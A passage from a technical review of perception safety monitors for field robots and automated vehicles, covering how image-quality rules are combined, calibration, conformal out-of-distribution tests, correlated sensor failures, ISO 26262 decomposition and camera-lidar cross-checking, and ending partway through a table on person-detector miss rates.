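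The researchers tested the functions on two simulated machines. One, run 2,002 times, was an underpowered car that had to gain momentum to climb a hill within 110 steps. The other, run 194 times, was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would get stuck. Each machine had two assumptions and two monitors.

The table shows how well each confidence predicted actual safety. The first two columns for each machine are the expected and the conservative calibration error. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

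| Monitor | Car: expected | Car: conservative | Car: AUC | Vehicle: expected | Vehicle: conservative | Vehicle: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
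| Power product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.784 | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

Every combination separated safe from unsafe moments better than either monitor did alone. The product was also better calibrated than both monitors, though it still overstated safety by up to 18 percentage points in some range of its output. No combination avoided overstating safety on both machines.

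With the more cautious calibration, logistic regression did avoid it on both, with conservative errors of −0.237 and −0.048. But it also underestimated safety in general, which raised its expected errors to 0.276 and 0.258. The product became conservative for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed for the car, where the second monitor had become less cautious at confidences above 90%. A machine would normally keep driving at those confidences, so a safety engineer would need to check that range separately.

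To use this method with image rules, engineers would need enough labelled images to turn each rule's output into a probability. They could start from the verdicts, so that if 70% of the images with a warn from FR are sharp enough, warn becomes 0.7, but each rule would then have only three possible confidences. Logistic regression and sequential Bayes also need recordings of all monitors at the same moments, whereas the product lets engineers calibrate each rule on its own data. But if BN and BF both reacted to the same problem, the product would count it twice and lower the confidence too far, which is safe but reduces working time.

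### Controlling false alarms with p-values

Calibrating a confidence requires examples of faults, but the method in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) needs only examples of normal operation. It is meant to detect when a trained model's output is untrustworthy, for instance because the input is unlike its training data. It uses several scores that measure in different ways how unusual an input is, with higher scores for more unusual inputs.

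Adding the scores up can hide a problem. Suppose two scores normally vary independently around 0, and a fault raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1. Their sum behaves exactly as before, so a test on the sum detects the fault no more often than it raises false alarms. Magesh and colleagues instead convert each score into a p-value, which measures how rare such a high score is in normal operation. With *n* normal calibration images, it is

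p = (1 + number of calibration images with a score at least as high) / (1 + n)

They then sort the K p-values from smallest to largest and reject the input if, for any position *i*, the i-th smallest is no greater than

α × i / (K × C), where C = (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

α is the permitted false-alarm rate, and ε allows for the limited number of calibration images. The sum in C makes the thresholds strict enough to be valid however the scores depend on each other.

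Suppose a robot has three scores, for blur, exposure and movement, and 999 calibration images. With α at 10% and ε at 0.2, C is 2.2, and one frame gives these results:

| Score | Calibration images at least as unusual | p-value | Threshold for its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 19 | 0.020 | 0.0152 |
| Exposure | 24 | 0.025 | 0.0303 |
| Movement | 399 | 0.400 | 0.0455 |

The blur score alone would not be enough to reject the frame, because its p-value of 0.020 is above the first threshold. But the second p-value is below the second threshold, so the robot rejects the frame. Two mild problems count as a serious one, much as in the top-down sequence, but here the thresholds come from a false-alarm limit. A single extreme score is also enough, so if the frame were blurrier than all 999 calibration images, its p-value would be 0.001 and the robot would reject it whatever the other scores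 were.

Given enough calibration images, the false-alarm rate obtained with the particular calibration set in use stays below α with a chosen probability. Many earlier guarantees hold only on average over all possible calibration sets, so the rate obtained with any one set may exceed α. In the example above, 90% confidence in the 10% limit would require close to 10,000 calibration images. A larger ε reduces this number but makes the test less sensitive.

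Dependence between p-values can invalidate simpler ways of combining them. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that Fisher's combination test, a standard method that multiplies p-values, is invalid when they are computed from a shared calibration set. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) is a more recent example of research on such tests.

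Magesh and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers, with 5,000 calibration images and a false-alarm rate of 10%. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the combination of 11 scores detected 97.0% to 98.0% of images from four other collections. Three existing single-score methods detected 92.3% to 96.0%, 82.8% to 91.0%, and 73.2% to 81.2%. On a second type of network, the combination detected 94.6% to 97.8%, while the weakest of the three ranged from 42.4% to 96.9% depending on the collection.

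This steadiness would be valuable on a robot, where the type of fault is not known in advance. However, the tests used images from entirely different collections, and a thin film of dirt on a familiar scene may be harder to detect. At ten frames per second, a 10% false-alarm rate would also mean one false alarm per second. The method gives no guarantee about missed faults, because that would require knowing what the faults look like.

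The test also needs the raw numbers behind the verdicts. If a rule returns bad on 2% of normal images, a bad verdict has a p-value of about 2%, however extreme the frame is. In the example above, that is too high to reject the frame by itself. The raw numbers remove this limit only if there are enough normal images. The farm dataset has 169 images labelled "perfect", so no p-value computed from them can be lower than 1/170, or 0.59%. With seven rules and α at 5%, the first threshold is at most 0.28%, even with ε at 0, so at least three rules would have to return very low p-values before the robot rejected a frame. It would accept every frame on which only FR reacted.

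## Do learned combinations perform better?

Learned decision trees scored best in the one direct comparison of handwritten and learned combinations of image rules. *Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems* compared the top-down, bottom-up and tree-inferred sequences with pruned and unpruned trees. The trees probably combined the rules better than these three sequences. But the scores are a weak measure of how many faults a scheme catches, and the random splits tested the trees mostly on kinds of fault that were also present in the training data. Handwritten rules should have their main advantage with faults missing from that data.

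### Three handwritten schemes against the trees

The researchers used two sets of 406 images, each with usability labels from 1 to 5. One was the agriculture set from their earlier paper, and the other came from an indoor setting. They split the images at random 200 times and averaged the results.

Based on these results, the researchers judged the top-down and bottom-up sequences "not feasible". The trees also beat the tree-inferred rules, but the researchers regard the trees and handwritten rules as complementary, because engineers can still use a handwritten rule to express a particular safety goal if the rule performs well enough.

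One flaw in the comparison helped the handwritten schemes. The algorithm grew new trees for each split, but the researchers did not rewrite the handwritten rules each time. They acknowledge that some of the images used to write those rules therefore also appeared in the test data. If an engineer fits a sequence to half of the 406 images and then tests it on a random half, the engineer will already have used about 100 of the 203 test images. The trees still performed better, which makes their lead more convincing.

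The handwritten sequences were also at a disadvantage because they had only verdicts as input, while the best trees used raw numbers. The gap between them therefore reflects both learning and better input. The proper comparison is with the trees that used verdicts, which scored lower than those that used raw numbers.

The study also tested particular sequences, and one bad line can ruin a sequence. Repairing the accepting line in the top-down sequence might have changed the result considerably, but the researchers did not try it. They also did not test worst-of on its own, so it is unclear whether the compound rules improved on this default, which they were meant to refine.

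### A high score for accepting everything

The measure itself is a larger problem, because a layer can get a high F1 without rejecting anything. If a share *p* of the images is usable, accepting all of them gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This is 0.912 for the agriculture set, and it would be 0.995 on a working robot with 99% usable frames.

A real safety layer beats this score only if

false alarms < p × faults caught

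For the agriculture set, this means the layer must reject fewer than 0.84 usable images for every unusable one it catches. Suppose a layer catches 50 of the 66 unusable images and rejects 50 of the 340 usable ones. Its F1 is 0.898, lower than the score for accepting everything, even though it removes about three quarters of the unusable images. An engineer who considers missing an unusable image 100 times as serious as rejecting a usable one would tolerate up to 100 wrong rejections for each unusable image caught.

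The table below gives the best usability results that Ingibergsson and colleagues published for each individual rule, using two thresholds per rule. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve from a separate test, which moved a single threshold through all its values. This area is close to 1 if the rule ranks nearly all usable images ahead of the unusable ones, and about 0.837 if it ranks them at random. The bottom row is calculated from the label counts.

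| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Area, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.8374 | 1.0000 | 0.9115 | 0.904 |
| BN | 0.8374 | 1.0000 | 0.9115 | 0.837 |
| BF | 0.9828 | 1.0000 | 0.9913 | 0.748 |
| FR | 0.8374 | 1.0000 | 0.9115 | 0.983 |
| CA bottom | 0.9052 | 0.9891 | 0.9453 | 0.790 |
| CA top | 0.8370 | 0.9971 | 0.9101 | 0.756 |
| Accept every image | 0.8374 | 1.0000 | 0.9115 | 0.837 (random order) |

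CA top does slightly worse than FB, BN and FR, which score the same as accepting every image. Only one set of counts fits CA top's precision and recall, in which it accepted all 66 unusable images and rejected one usable image.

On two other labels, FB and FR do no better than accepting every image. For sharpness, both have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8571, which equals 348/406, the share of images outside the two lowest sharpness labels. For covered lenses, both have a precision of 0.9236, which equals 375/406, the share outside the five lowest labels. Ingibergsson and colleagues took FR's usability result as a sign that the dataset is skewed.

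BF appears to be the exception, with an F1 of 0.9913 for both usability and sharpness, but its sharpness score does not fit the label counts. With 406 images, its sharpness precision of 0.9901 and recall of 0.9925 are possible only with 399 correct acceptances, 4 missed faults and 3 false alarms. These add up to 406, so BF cannot have correctly rejected any image. Yet 28 images have the lowest sharpness label, and under the soft boundaries the paper describes, each must count as either a correct rejection or a missed fault. Either the scoring was more lenient than described or the published figure is wrong.

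Ingibergsson and colleagues also checked whether their thresholds would work on new images. They chose thresholds on a random half of the set, tested them on the other half and repeated this 200 times. For FR on usability, the average F1 was 0.912 on the training images and 0.907 on the test images. They took the small difference as a sign that the thresholds were not overfitted.

A layer that accepts everything would also pass this check, because it has nothing to overfit. Its precision in each half would be the share of images in that half that are usable, which has a standard deviation of 0.0183. The published standard deviation of FR's test precision is almost the same, at 0.0182. The check shows that FR's score is stable, but it could be stable because FR rejected almost nothing.

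### Thresholds that may have hidden the faults

With one threshold, FR and FB rank the images best and BF ranks them worst, but with two thresholds BF ranks them best. The direction of the thresholds may explain this. In the notation of *Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems*, every threshold is an upper limit, so high values indicate a fault. That is correct for BF, but for FR and FB low values are suspicious.

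If the search for two thresholds treated high values of FR and FB as faults, it would have rejected the sharpest and best-exposed images first, and the best thresholds would have been so high that the rules rejected nothing. Ingibergsson and colleagues did find that the best thresholds for FR on sharpness were at or near the maximum. They suspected a problem with the filter or the labels instead, and the published figures don't show which explanation is right. They also give two very different areas for FR when only images with usability label 1 count as bad, 0.998 in one place and 0.837 in another.

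Whatever the cause, thresholds like these would seriously affect the comparison with the trees. The verdict thresholds in the later study also came from precision-recall curves, following the researchers' earlier method. If FR always returned ok, neither a sequence of compound rules nor a tree given the verdicts could use it to detect blur. A tree given the raw numbers could choose its own threshold and would learn from the labels that low values are bad.

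This would explain part of the lead that raw numbers had over verdicts. If so, engineers could recover much of the lost performance by correcting a few thresholds, without learning the combination. A useful test would be to set the verdict thresholds to the best tree's cuts on FR and FB and score the handwritten sequences again.

### The airport recordings

The researchers' second experiment used a much larger dataset with a better balance of labels. In August 2017, they recorded 4,471 images over two days at Odense Airport in Denmark, using the stereo camera of a robot built to collect golf balls. An operator steered the robot remotely while up to two people moved around in front of it. A second part of the recordings contained the staged faults.

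They drew training, test and validation sets of 545 images each from these recordings, with 109 images per usability label, and repeated the random split 192 times. If labels 3 to 5 count as usable, 60% of the images in each set are usable, so accepting every image would give an F1 of only 0.75, compared with 0.912 on the agriculture set. A high F1 therefore means more here than on the agriculture set.

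The researchers found that the new trees scored higher on the airport images than the handwritten schemes had on the older images, and concluded from these comparisons that decision trees were suitable. But they did not run the handwritten schemes on the airport images. The two sets of scores come from different cameras, places and shares of usable images, so the difference between them does not measure how much learning helped. The lower baseline makes the trees' result more impressive, but the strong contrast between clean images and staged faults may have made the task easier.

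The airport experiment compared pruned and unpruned trees directly. The pruned trees had a higher average F1 on both the test and validation sets, and the difference was significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test. This test takes the difference in F1 between the two trees on each split and checks whether the average difference is too large to attribute to chance.

The test makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because all 192 splits draw on the same recordings. It treats them as 192 independent experiments, so an average difference of only 0.17 standard deviations is enough for significance:

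2.35 / √192 = 0.17

If the difference in F1 varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.02, an average gain of 0.0034 would be statistically significant. The researchers could make an even smaller gain significant by running more splits, without new images. A common correction for overlapping splits adds the ratio of test images to training images to the 1/192 in the variance. With 545 of each, that ratio is 1, and the average difference would have to be about 2.35 standard deviations, or 0.047 in this example, to be significant.

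Pruning does have independent support, however. In *Decision Tree Pruning*, Weiss and Indurkhya (1994) tested how well cross-validation picks the right tree size. For samples of at least 200 cases, they found that ten-fold cross-validation was nearly unbiased, whereas leaving the tree unpruned was highly biased. The airport training sets are well above that size, so the direction of the result is expected. The study supports pruning a learned tree but does not address whether a learned tree is better than a handwritten sequence.

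### Near-copies in the test set

A camera on a slowly moving robot takes many almost identical pictures. If one frame with a muddy lens is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the tree can classify the second correctly because the two frames have nearly the same seven values. It can do this without having learned anything that would help with a different patch of mud.

The training set contains 545 of the 4,471 images, or 12.2%. If a test frame has ten near-copies in the recording, and each has a 12.2% chance of being in the training set, the chance that at least one of them is there is

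1 − (1 − 0.122)^10 = 73%

The figure is higher for rarer labels because the researchers drew the same number of images for each label, so they used a larger share of the images with rare labels.

Near-copies help a flexible model more than a simple one. A tree trained on raw numbers can place narrow cuts around the values of a particular scene, whereas a tree trained on verdicts can only distinguish ok, warn and bad. A handwritten sequence based only on the hazards gains nothing from near-copies. They could therefore make the advantage of learning look larger than it is. Pruning would not reliably fix this, because the images used to decide how far to prune may also be near-copies.

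The labels add further uncertainty because one researcher, the first author, labelled all 4,471 images. A person detector missed people far more often in the images labelled bad, which suggests that the labels are broadly sensible, but another person might draw the line between labels 2 and 3 in a different place. A tree trained on one person's labels can learn that person's habits and score higher on the test as a result, while an engineer working from the hazards may have a different idea of what is usable.

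### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give all the schemes the same information. Several engineers would each write a sequence using only the training images and the list of hazards, and the algorithm would use the same training images. Each method would be tested with fixed verdict thresholds and again with thresholds that the engineer or algorithm chooses. The results would separate the benefit of learning the combination from the benefit of better thresholds, and show how much handwritten sequences vary between engineers.

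The test images should come from recordings not used in training. The researchers had images from a farm, an indoor setting and an airport, so they could have trained on two of these and tested on the third. It would also be useful to leave out one kind of fault at a time, for instance by training without images of water on the lens and then testing on them. A tree may not have needed FR to separate the remaining images, whereas an engineer who had listed water as a hazard would have written a line for it.

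Such a test would also need simple baselines: accepting everything, taking the worst verdict, and using the best single rule. Learned methods do not always beat such baselines at detecting faults, as the driving-simulator experiment by Antonante and colleagues showed.

To compare safety layers, engineers need to see missed faults and false alarms separately. For example, they could set every layer to reject 2% of usable images and compare how many unusable images each one accepts. A single score can also help if it treats detected faults as the positives. Accepting everything would then score 0, and the layer that catches 50 of the 66 unusable images with 50 false alarms would score 0.60. This would reverse their ranking under the published measure.

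The thesis *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* uses the trade-off between risk and coverage to connect a model's performance with functional-safety requirements. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of those inputs on which it fails. If an unusable image counts as a failure, accepting all the agriculture images gives 100% coverage and a 16.3% risk. The layer in the example accepts 306 images, 16 of them unusable, which gives 75.4% coverage and a 5.2% risk. A safety engineer can compare the risk directly with a permitted limit, which is not possible with F1.

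The number of unusable test images limits how precisely two schemes can be compared. Half of the agriculture set contains about 33 of them. If a scheme misses 10% of these images, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so a scheme that misses 5% could easily look worse than one that misses 10%. An airport test set has 218 images with label 1 or 2, which reduces the margin to about ±4 points.

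Even that margin holds only if the images are independent. If the 218 images came from 20 staged faults, with about 11 similar frames of each, the margin could be closer to 13 points. Recording longer sequences of the same faults would hardly reduce it. To narrow it, the researchers would need to record more separate faults, such as different kinds of dirt on different days and in different light.

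## How far can the rules be treated as independent?

The seven image rules are independent only in that the software evaluates each one separately. They would be statistically independent if an error by one rule made an error by another neither more nor less likely. Separate evaluation does not guarantee this, because all seven rules read frames from the same camera. For example, if the camera's automatic exposure brightens a dirty picture until its pixels spread over many histogram bins, FB, BN and BF may all wrongly return ok.

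### Two rules that miss the same faults

Suppose two rules test for the same fault and each misses it with probability *p*. The correlation ρ between their misses is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always miss the same frames. The probability that both miss a fault is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two rules each miss 10% of faults, the share of faults missed by both is 1% when the rules are independent, 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 10% at a correlation of 1. At 0.5, the second rule catches 45% of the faults the first one misses, compared with 90% if the rules were independent.

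Correlation increases the chance that both rules miss a fault by a larger factor when each rule misses few faults. Two independent rules that each miss 0.1% of faults would both miss one in a million. At a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss about 500 in a million, and at 0.01 they would both miss about 11.

Rules that share no code can still be correlated, because some faults are harder to detect than others. Suppose a fifth of the smears on a lens are thin, and each of two rules misses 40% of the thin smears and 2.5% of the thick ones. Each rule then misses 10% of all smears. Even if the rules' errors are independent within each type of smear, both miss the same 3.25% of all smears, a correlation of 0.25.

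Rules that test for different faults can have negatively correlated misses, which is an advantage. Suppose half of the unusable frames are blurred and half are badly exposed. Each fault has its own rule, which returns bad on 90% of the frames with that fault and 2% of the frames with the other. Each rule then misses 54% of all unusable frames. If the rules were independent, both would miss 29% of these frames, but they both miss only 9.8%, because each rule catches most of the frames the other misses. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the benefit of combining FR with an exposure rule, but it can greatly overestimate the benefit of adding a third or fourth exposure rule.

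### The effect on each kind of combination

The table shows how correlation affects three rules that test for the same fault and each miss it 10% of the time. Its figures hold if the rules all give the same verdict on some share of the faults and err independently on the rest. That share equals the correlation between any two rules.

| Correlation | Missed by worst-of, two rules | Missed by worst-of, three rules | Missed when two of three must alarm |
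|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.05% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Worst-of loses the most from correlation between rules, because its low miss rate depends on at least one rule catching what the others miss. At a correlation of 0.5, a third rule hardly helps, and adding more rules of this kind would never bring the miss rate below 5%. Correlation does preserve some operating time, because more of the rules' false alarms fall on the same frames. Two rules that each reject 2% of usable frames together reject 3.96% if independent and 2.98% at a correlation of 0.5.

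A weighted vote counts the same evidence twice when rules are correlated. Suppose BF and BN each return bad on 30% of unusable frames and 2% of usable ones. One bad verdict multiplies the odds that the frame is unusable by 15, so the vote multiplies them by 225 if both rules return bad. If 1% of all frames are unusable, the vote gives a 69% probability that this frame is unusable. But if BN always repeats BF's verdict, it adds no evidence, and the correct probability is 13%. If both rules return ok, the vote underestimates the probability that the frame is unusable.

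A decision tree partly avoids this problem because testing BN adds little once the tree has tested BF, and each leaf counts its unusable images directly instead of multiplying separate probabilities. However, the tree also learns accidental correlations in its training images, such as the link between a frozen camera and a dark picture in the staged recordings.

Engineers would need many faults to measure the correlation directly. Suppose two rules each miss 10% of the 66 unusable images in the agriculture set. On average, both rules would miss the same 0.7 images if they were independent and 3.6 if their correlation were 0.5. Three or more shared misses would therefore be fairly strong evidence of correlation, but one or two would be weak evidence either way. The set has even fewer images of any single kind of fault, such as blur.

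### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system runs them on the same input and uses the majority result. Software engineers once hoped that versions written this way would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

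Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Before accepting a program, the researchers required it to pass 200 random tests. They used a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 on one million more random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

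Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed, and the other four did so on more than 99%. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, exactly eight would fail together only about once in five billion tests, even with every program failing on 1% of inputs. Knight and Leveson reject the independence model at the 99% confidence level, according to the conclusion of their paper as quoted by Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*.

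They had suspected that people working alone still make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as handling boundary conditions. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the most difficult, which is consistent with this suspicion. The same mechanism applies to the thin smears.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had described their work inaccurately, and stressed that they had tested only one aspect of the method, whether failures are statistically independent. The result does not show that using several versions is useless. The experiment also used a single task and programmers who mostly had only a few months of work experience, so the correlation may not be as strong for professional teams. But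 an engineer who multiplies failure rates needs evidence that the failures are independent, and the experiment removed the main reason for assuming it.

Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, examined how much more reliable several versions of a program are than one, which depends on how far their faults cause independent failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for very reliable software. For example, to be 95% confident that fewer than one fault in a million escapes both of two safety rules, engineers would have to test the rules on about three million separate faults without a single joint miss.

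The seven image rules differ from each other more than the 27 programs did, because each computes a different quantity. The experiment is most relevant to an engineer who distrusts FR and wants a second blur check to confirm it. A check written by another programmer from the same description would probably repeat some of FR's errors, including its false alarm on the smooth wall, so a check that uses a different measurement is a better choice. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program again because language models have made them easy to write. Making versions easier to write does not prevent shared errors, and versions from the same model may well share more errors than those of the 27 students.

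### Decomposition in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, gives safety requirements an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D calling for the most rigorous development. Under certain conditions, the standard allows decomposition, in which engineers split a requirement between two elements with lower levels. For example, two ASIL B elements can together fulfil an ASIL D requirement.

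*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW applied the standard to a system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. According to the paper, decomposition requires the elements to be sufficiently independent and each to comply with the original requirement by itself.

The second condition is harder for perception systems to meet. No camera, radar or lidar detects every pedestrian in all conditions, so none of these channels can comply by itself with a requirement to do so. Werling and colleagues conclude that each channel has to keep the original integrity level, even if a second channel would prevent the first one's errors from affecting the vehicle. They consider this a limitation of the standard and suggest that a revised version could allow a numerical analysis instead.

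The image rules do not meet these conditions either. If the requirement is to reject every unusable frame, FR does not meet it, because it accepts sharp frames that are overexposed. Engineers could narrow the requirement to exposure and assign it to FB and BF, which both test for it. But those two rules use the same histogram, so it would be hard to argue that they are sufficiently independent.

Ingibergsson and colleagues mention decomposition as an example of a standard that allows combined safety functions to increase safety. They state that the sum of their own rules does not in itself increase safety, and that they combine the rules to make a clear statement about the system's integrity. This second position is more careful, since a new rule increases safety only if it catches faults that the existing rules miss and the combination then acts on the new rule's verdict.

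### A voter with a hidden common cause

Werling and colleagues show why independence is so attractive to engineers. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the limited data, the researchers add one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake with probability

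p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about once in 91,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, the engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

Now suppose that one rare condition makes all three sensors miss the pedestrian in one encounter out of 10,000. This adds 10 × 10⁻⁵ to the result, so the car fails about ten times as often as calculated. The 1,000 test encounters would probably not reveal it, since the condition has a 90% chance of not occurring in any of them.

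Even sensors that work on different principles can share causes of failure. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to separate stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same stopped car. They therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for each scenario, for instance only on stationary objects, and account for the remaining shared influences in a probability model. They also keep any factor that affects several sensors, even weakly, because it can still raise the risk of a joint failure.

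Engineers could do the same with image rules by measuring miss rates separately for thin and thick smears. In the earlier example, multiplying the rates within each group gives the correct 3.25%, while multiplying the overall rates gives 1%. The method works only for influences engineers have thought of and can record.

A common cause can also affect the safe state. Rain shortens the distance at which a vehicle detects obstacles and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. A field robot on wet ground may get mud on its lens when its brakes are least effective, so its engineers should not calculate the risks of poor detection and poor braking separately.

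### Checking the camera against another sensor

A second sensor removes many of the causes that the image rules share. Low sun that washes out a camera picture does not affect a radar's range measurements. According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), a monitor needs a redundant sensor source to check whether the main system has missed an object or reported one that does not exist.

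Some shared causes remain. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software can freeze or delay data before the vehicle merges it, and that a calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears healthy. The programs that interpret the data can also err together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found it hard to reduce the correlation between two neural networks' errors below 0.5 when both used data from the same sensor, even with separate training data and network designs. The paper notes that this figure does not directly apply to a camera paired with a lidar. A measured correlation for that pair would be more useful here, but none seems to have been published, even recently.

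Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor that compares camera and lidar detections. It is part of a safety architecture they call a dependability cage. The monitor uses the vehicle's speed, steering angle and other data to calculate a region of interest around the vehicle, and discards all objects outside it. It then compares the class, distance, width and height of the remaining objects in the camera and lidar lists, and reports that the lists are consistent if the differences stay within set limits.

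The researchers tested the monitor on a stationary model car at a scale of 1:8, in three scenes:

| Scene | Detected by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden pedestrian outside the region | Lidar only | Consistent |
| Wooden pedestrian inside the region | Lidar only | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the region | Camera and lidar | Consistent |

All three results were as intended, but none of the scenes tests whether the two channels fail independently. Such a test would need an object that both channels might miss, and the monitor reports two empty lists as consistent. Both channels also use the same type of image detector, YOLO Nano, and the researchers calculated the distances to objects from the lidar data, so an error there could affect both lists in the same way.

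Correlation also makes such a monitor look better than it is. If camera and lidar each miss 10% of objects independently, they disagree on 18% of objects and both miss the same 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 9% but both miss the same 5.5%. The monitor then raises half as many alarms, so engineers who judged it by how rarely the sensors disagree would prefer the correlated pair, even though that pair misses more than five times as many objects.

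*Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) also tries to make the second channel different in method. Its monitor checks the main system's object list against lidar data using simple geometry. It estimates the height of the road surface from the slope between neighbouring lidar points, counting slopes of up to 5 degrees as road. It treats points well above the road but low enough for the car to hit as obstacles. For ambiguous points, the monitor also consults two neural networks, one for lidar data and one for camera images. The networks can add points to the set of obstacles but never remove one that the geometric test has clearly identified, a safeguard the paper calls "overlook prevention". A network error can therefore cause a false alarm or leave a doubtful case unresolved, but it cannot hide a clear obstacle.

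The paper gives a miss rate below 0.2% and a false-alarm rate below 2% for the monitor. It also reports that more than 99.8% of the relevant objects in a public driving dataset contained more than two lidar points, and that the few without any were completely hidden from view. These figures support the use of lidar, but they do not show how often the monitor and the main system miss the same object. If the main system misses 1% of objects, the monitor misses 0.2%, and their misses are independent, both systems will miss the same object in one case out of 50,000. If the monitor misses only objects that the main system also misses, this rises to one in 500. The first figure is more plausible with a geometric test than with a second neural network, although both systems could have difficulty detecting a low object close to the road surface.

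### Requiring more of the same evidence

Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, look for more reliable decisions without adding a sensor. They divide the area around a car into grid cells, and the perception software labels each cell as occupied or free. Before the car swerves into the oncoming lane, it has to establish that an obstacle blocks its own lane. A simple condition would require at least one occupied cell among the 15 ahead. But if every relevant obstacle covers at least six cells, the car can require up to six occupied cells without changing the decision it would make with perfect perception.

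With imperfect perception, the stricter condition prevents many unnecessary swerves. Fränzle and Hein assume that the software detects 85% of occupied cells, wrongly reports 20% of free cells as occupied, and makes each error independently. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last column is a new calculation for the case where all 15 cells share one outcome half the time, for example because the software mistakes a large shadow for an obstacle.

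| Occupied cells required | Real obstacle of six cells detected | False obstacle, independent errors | False obstacle, half of outcomes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9998% | 96.5% | 58.2% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 60.2% | 40.1% |
| 6 | 83.4% | 6.1% | 13.1% |

Fränzle and Hein also describe an optimisation method that finds the condition with the highest detection rate for a given limit on false obstacles. They had no experimental results yet, and they expect errors in neighbouring cells to be related in practice. The last column shows that the effect can then be much weaker, although they assume it would be similar. They also expect the gains to grow exponentially with a finer grid, but with half of the outcomes shared, the software would still report a false obstacle at least 10% of the time, however many cells the grid had.

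## How much operation does a stricter decision cost?

A safety layer that rejects every frame misses no faults, so the number of missed faults means little unless we also know how much operation is lost. *Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems* measures this loss as uptime cost, the share of fully usable images that the layer rejects. Blaxtair (2025), which makes pedestrian-detection cameras, gives the commercial view on a slide, "No false alarm, it kills the product", but this is a vendor's opinion rather than a measurement.

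### Screening images for a person detector

The researchers used pruned decision trees to screen the airport images for YOLOv2, a neural network that detects people and other objects. They compared three policies: trusting every image, rejecting the bad ones, and trusting only the ok ones. They tested each policy on 192 random samples, again balanced across the five usability labels. The trial used recordings rather than the moving robot, so it measured lost images but not lost working time.

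A tree that rejected exactly the images with labels 1 and 2 would remove 218 of the 545 images in a sample, or 40%. The researchers report that rejecting bad images removed about that many. Trusting only ok images removed more, because with soft boundaries up to 327 images can fall into the warn region. *Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems* reports that the safety layer drastically reduced the number of missed people but also reduced uptime somewhat.

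Part of that reduction is trivial, since a detector that sees fewer images has fewer chances to miss anyone. The researchers' counts for the whole set of recordings show how much more the usability labels can achieve. The counts cover only images with people in them:

| Usability | Images with people | YOLO found someone | YOLO found nobody | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,942 | 1,922 | 20 | 1.0% |
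| Bad | 607 | 405 | 202 | 33.3% |

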